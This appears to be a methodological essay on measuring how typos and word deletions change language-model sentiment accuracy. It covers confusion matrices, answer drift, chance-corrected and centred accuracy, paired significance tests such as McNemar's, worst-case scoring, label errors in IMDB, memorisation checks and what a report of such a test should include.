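A confusion matrix counts each kind of answer for each stored label. The one below shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. It gives three invented results on 500 positive and 500 negative reviews for a model that had 94% accuracy before the edits.

| Pattern after the edits | Positive reviews: answered positive / negative / unreadable | Negative reviews: answered positive / negative / unreadable | Accuracy |
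|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in both directions | 370 / 130 / 0 | 130 / 370 / 0 | 74% |
| Drift towards "negative" | 250 / 250 / 0 | 10 / 490 / 0 | 74% |
| Unreadable answers | 370 / 25 / 105 | 25 / 370 / 105 | 74% |

With the drift, the model gets more negative reviews right than the roughly 470 it would have got before the edits. Someone using it to find complaints might not notice a problem, but someone looking for praise would miss half of the positive reviews.

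How much a drift toward one label helps accuracy also depends on the mix of labels. SST-2's 872 validation sentences are split almost evenly between negative and positive, but AdvGLUE's test set for the same task has 590 negative and 830 positive texts, so a program that always answers "positive" scores 58.5%. Three of the models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 57.9% and 58.6%. That may be a coincidence, but the accuracies alone aren't enough to rule out that those models answered "positive" nearly every time.

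A model can mislabel one class more often than the other even when the reviews are unedited. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) examines product reviews that models misclassified. For French, each large language model labelled 14 to 21 positive reviews as negative, and 67% to 79% of these contained words such as "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). A researcher therefore needs a confusion matrix for the unedited reviews too, to see whether the edits caused the imbalance or only enlarged it.

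Ryu and colleagues asked models to decide which of two people, if either, a passage supported. When the passages contained typos and other surface errors at realistic rates, answers changed from "neither" to one of the people up to 120 times as often as the reverse. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a single surviving fragment is enough to trigger a choice, while recognising a neutral passage takes the whole context. The task isn't sentiment classification, but the result is a reason not to assume that damaged text always makes a model more cautious or more "neutral".

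### The margin over guessing

Because a two-class model can score 50% by guessing, a raw accuracy drop makes the loss look smaller than it is. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use a measure that corrects for this. If *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing, the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps is

*R* = 100 × (edited accuracy − *c*) / (clean accuracy − *c*)

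GPT-4o's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.3% to 70.9%, a relative drop of 21%. Its margin over the 50% expected from guessing fell from 40.3 points to 20.9, a loss of about 48%. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 62.2%, which reduced its margin by 67%.

If GPT-4o guessed on some sentences and kept its usual accuracy on the rest, it would have had to guess on 48% of all sentences to produce the drop in accuracy. At the higher edit rate, a six-letter opinion word would lose a letter in only 26% of sentences.

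*R* is unstable for a model that starts near chance, since a fall from 52% to 51% gives an *R* of 50%. It becomes negative when a search pushes accuracy below 50%. Unreadable answers also distort it, because a model that stops giving valid labels can fall to 0% without choosing a wrong label.

Chance level matters when comparing datasets. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on IMDB, SST-2, five-class Yelp and a set of financial sentences, with increasing amounts of noise. Accuracy fell significantly on all four, least on IMDB and most on Yelp. They suggest that Yelp's lower chance level may explain the difference. The noise included deleted words as well as typos, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from the typos.

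### Separating answer bias from lost ability

A drift towards one label can lower accuracy even when a model still distinguishes positive from negative reviews. Suppose perturbing the text makes the model favour "negative" for every review, but less strongly for the positive ones. Its scores still distinguish the two groups, but the threshold between the labels is in the wrong place.

In their November 2026 study, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure this with what they call centred accuracy:

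1. Record the model's score for each permitted answer on every damaged text. The scores are log-probabilities, which are closer to zero for more probable answers.
2. Average the scores for each answer over all the texts.
3. Subtract these averages from the scores for each text.
4. Take the answer that now has the highest score, and compute accuracy as usual.

Suppose the average scores on the damaged reviews are −1.6 for "positive" and −0.3 for "negative". One review has scores of −0.9 and −0.6, so the model answers "negative". Subtracting the averages gives +0.7 and −0.3, which changes the answer to "positive". The model scored this review as more positive than average, but its general bias toward "negative" on damaged reviews had outweighed that difference.

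The study tests eight large language models on texts damaged by removing all words of one kind, such as nouns, or by shuffling words. It doesn't test letter edits. On MNLI, a set of inference problems with three possible answers, removing nouns raised the share of GPT-4o's most frequent answer from 38% to 65%. Centring, which corrects for a constant preference for some answers, reduced the measured accuracy drop from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so that preference accounted for about a quarter of the drop. The correction was larger for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which kept 22% of its above-chance performance as measured by raw accuracy and 49% as measured by centred accuracy.

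A shift in answers doesn't always lower accuracy in this way. On a harder inference set, the share of Qwen3.8-27B's most frequent answer rose from 39% to 59%, but raw accuracy fell by about 32 points and centred accuracy by about 33. The model had lost the ability to tell the answers apart, and moving the dividing line couldn't restore it.

Centring suits IMDB and SST-2 because about half of their reviews are positive. If 80% of the reviews were negative, the average scores would partly reflect that imbalance, and subtracting them would remove a correct preference for the negative label. The method also needs answer scores, which some hosted models don't provide. Without them, a confusion matrix can show a drift towards one label, but not how much accuracy a better decision threshold would recover.

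### A paired comparison of 1,000 reviews

Once the scoring is sound, the remaining question is whether chance could explain the drop. Suppose a model labels 1,000 reviews before and after the edits, with these results:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 910 | 30 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 50 |

Accuracy is 94% on the clean text and 92% on the edited text, a drop of 2 points, or 2.1% in relative terms. The flip rate is 4%.

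The same reviews appear in both conditions, so the comparison is paired. Only the 40 flips carry information about the change. With *b* = 30 new errors, *c* = 10 corrections and *N* = 1,000 reviews, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of the drop is

√{ [ (*b* + *c*)/*N* − ((*b* − *c*)/*N*)² ] / *N* } = √(0.0396 / 1,000) ≈ 0.63 points

The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

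A researcher who has only the two accuracies must treat them as coming from separate samples. The standard error is then

√{ (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 1,000 } ≈ 1.14 points

and the interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2 points. It includes zero, so the same data no longer establish that the edits did any harm. The unpaired calculation is less precise because it allows for the possibility that one sample happened to contain easier reviews, which can't happen when both conditions use the same ones.

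Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the paired design needed fewer test items in all 40 comparisons between language models, by a median factor of 2.15. In the example above, the factor is 3.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point drop with a 4% flip rate, a researcher needs about 780 reviews with a paired test and about 2,550 per condition without one. Kotawala also warns against adapting the output of calculators made for unpaired tests, because a common shortcut gives about half the required number of items, for example 515 instead of 1,028.

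### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for such data, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain for comparisons between two models. Here, the two "models" are the same model with clean and with edited reviews. If the edits did no systematic harm, a flip would be equally likely to be an error or a correction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

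χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 40 coin tosses would split 30 to 10 or more unevenly. That probability is about 0.2%, so chance is a poor explanation for the split.

The exact test is safer than the approximate one when few answers flip. Kotawala gives a case in which two models differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gives a probability of 4.9%, just under the usual 5% limit, and the exact test gives 5.4%. With 100 sentences, as in FLUKE, a model would have to make at least six new errors, with no corrections, for the fall in accuracy to be significant. Five would be too few, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

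Card and colleagues show that small tests also tend to overstate significant differences, because only an exaggerated result could have passed the significance threshold. They estimated in 2020 that an improvement over the best model on SST-2's 1,821 test sentences had to be about one point to have an 80% chance of being detected. Differences of a few tenths of a point between edited conditions are usually too small to interpret on such data.

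McNemar's test also can't identify the cause of a drop in accuracy. Unreadable answers and changed labels produce new errors too, and with enough reviews these errors will make the result significant.

### Repeating the random edits

A program that edits text at random damages different words each time it runs, so a researcher can make several edited versions of each review. Khomiakov and Frellsen ran every noise level five times and tested whether accuracy declined as the noise increased. The average over the runs estimates the accuracy to expect after a new random edit, and it also accounts for any variation in the model's replies.

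Results for five versions of the same review are not independent, because an ambiguous review will probably be hard in all five. To calculate a confidence interval from five versions of 1,000 reviews, the researcher should first average the results for each review and then measure how the 1,000 averages vary. Adding more versions of each review reduces the uncertainty due to the placement of typos, but not the uncertainty due to the choice of reviews, which requires a larger sample of reviews.

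Scoring a model on the worst version of each review measures how often it classifies every tested version correctly, so the score depends on how many versions are tested. Suppose a model gets every clean review right, and each random edit independently has a 2% chance of causing an error. If each version contains one edit, expected accuracy across the edited versions is 98%, but expected accuracy on the worst version is about 82% with 10 versions per review and 36% with 50.

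| Versions per review | Average accuracy | Reviews with every version right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% |
| 100 | 98% | 13% |

Testing more perturbed versions of each text lowers worst-case accuracy but leaves average accuracy about the same. Keeping only the worst version of each text turns random editing into a simple search for edits that cause errors, so a worst-case result means little unless the number of versions is also reported.

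Researchers might instead repeat the whole test and report the run with the lowest accuracy, which exaggerates the drop much less. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the lowest of five runs will be about 0.6 points below the average.

### Wrong labels in the datasets

All of these calculations treat the stored labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels in the IMDB test set. A program flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 reviews as possibly mislabeled, and five people looked at each flagged review. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three of the five supported the stored label. The researchers estimated a label error rate of 3.9% for Amazon product reviews.

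Most of the 725 labels are doubtful rather than clearly wrong. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173 reviews, and there was no majority for the other 552. An "error" here means the text doesn't match the reviewer's score, as when someone praises a film at length but gives it 4 out of 10.

Wrong labels make a drop look slightly smaller. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels in a two-class test. On those reviews, a model scores a point only if it misjudges the text, so new misjudgements raise its score there while lowering it everywhere else. The result is

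measured drop = (1 − 2*e*) × true drop

if the edits affect both groups equally. With *e* at 2.9%, the measured drop is 94% of the true one. GPT-4o's 17.1 points on IMDB would correspond to a true drop of about 18.2. Label errors therefore can't explain why the drops in the GPT test were so large.

Doubtful labels affect clean accuracy and the flip rate more than they affect the accuracy drop. GPT-4o misclassified 3.6% of the clean IMDB reviews, not much more than the share with doubtful labels, so many of its "errors" may be reasonable readings. Reviews that people disagree about are probably also close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change can flip the answer in either direction, which would raise the flip rate more than the accuracy drop.

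### Reviews in the training data

IMDB, Yelp and SST-2 have been public for more than a decade, and language models are trained on large parts of the web. A model's training data may therefore include test reviews, perhaps with their labels. If the model produces a memorised label only when the text is intact, the drop in accuracy will overstate its sensitivity to the edits. The drop will understate that sensitivity if the undamaged words are enough to trigger the memorised label.

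There is little evidence on whether models have memorised SST-2. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each sentence and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. The model found the exact word in about 14% of the SST-2 sentences, compared with 23% to 35% for tasks with pairs of texts. The lower rate gives no sign of unusual memorisation, but a short sentence also provides less context for guessing, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The study did not include IMDB or Yelp.

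They had better data for inference problems, because the training text of the OLMo models is public. They applied several kinds of word-level damage and compared problems whose source text appeared in an earlier version of that training data with problems whose source text didn't. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, when about 4 would be expected to by chance, and the differences went in both directions. Having seen the source text apparently didn't make the models more robust, although this is weak evidence about the effect of having seen a review together with its label.

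New text is the most convincing control for memorisation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 inference problems based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. For sentiment, a researcher could collect reviews posted after the model's training ended, apply the same edits, and compare the drop in accuracy with that on IMDB. The 173 clearly mislabelled IMDB reviews offer an easier test. A model that has memorised their labels should often reproduce them, while one that uses only the text should usually predict a different label.

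### What to report

The table lists the details a reader needs to repeat this kind of test and interpret its result. Tao and colleagues left out many of them.

| Topic | Details |
|---|---|
| Reviews | Dataset and version, portion used, number of reviews, method of selection, share of each label |
| Model | Exact version, date of the test, sampling settings, reasoning on or off, limit on the length of replies |
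| Prompt | Full instruction, any solved examples, and whether the edits could reach either |
| Edits | Types, protected letters and words, limits per word and per review, code and random seed |
| Edit rate | Intended rate and its unit, actual share of characters and words altered, share of reviews left unchanged |
| Selection of edits | Random or searched, number of versions per review, number of queries, average or worst result |
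| Scoring | Rule for turning replies into labels, number of unreadable answers before and after the edits |
| Results | Clean and edited accuracy, chance level, new errors and corrections, paired interval, both confusion matrices |
| Controls | Flips when the model receives the same clean review twice, human labels for both versions, results on new reviews |

A report of the test should list the actual edit rate separately from the intended one, because the two can differ a good deal. At a nominal rate of 30%, Ryu and colleagues' programs altered between 16% and 47% of the tokens, depending on the type of noise. If the test is meant to represent ordinary typing, the report should also include a measure of how natural the typos look. Zhao and colleagues had both people and a language model judge this.

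Publishing every edited review with the model's raw reply would be more useful than any summary, because other researchers could recount the unreadable answers, relabel the reviews and calculate the paired interval, even after the company has withdrawn the model.
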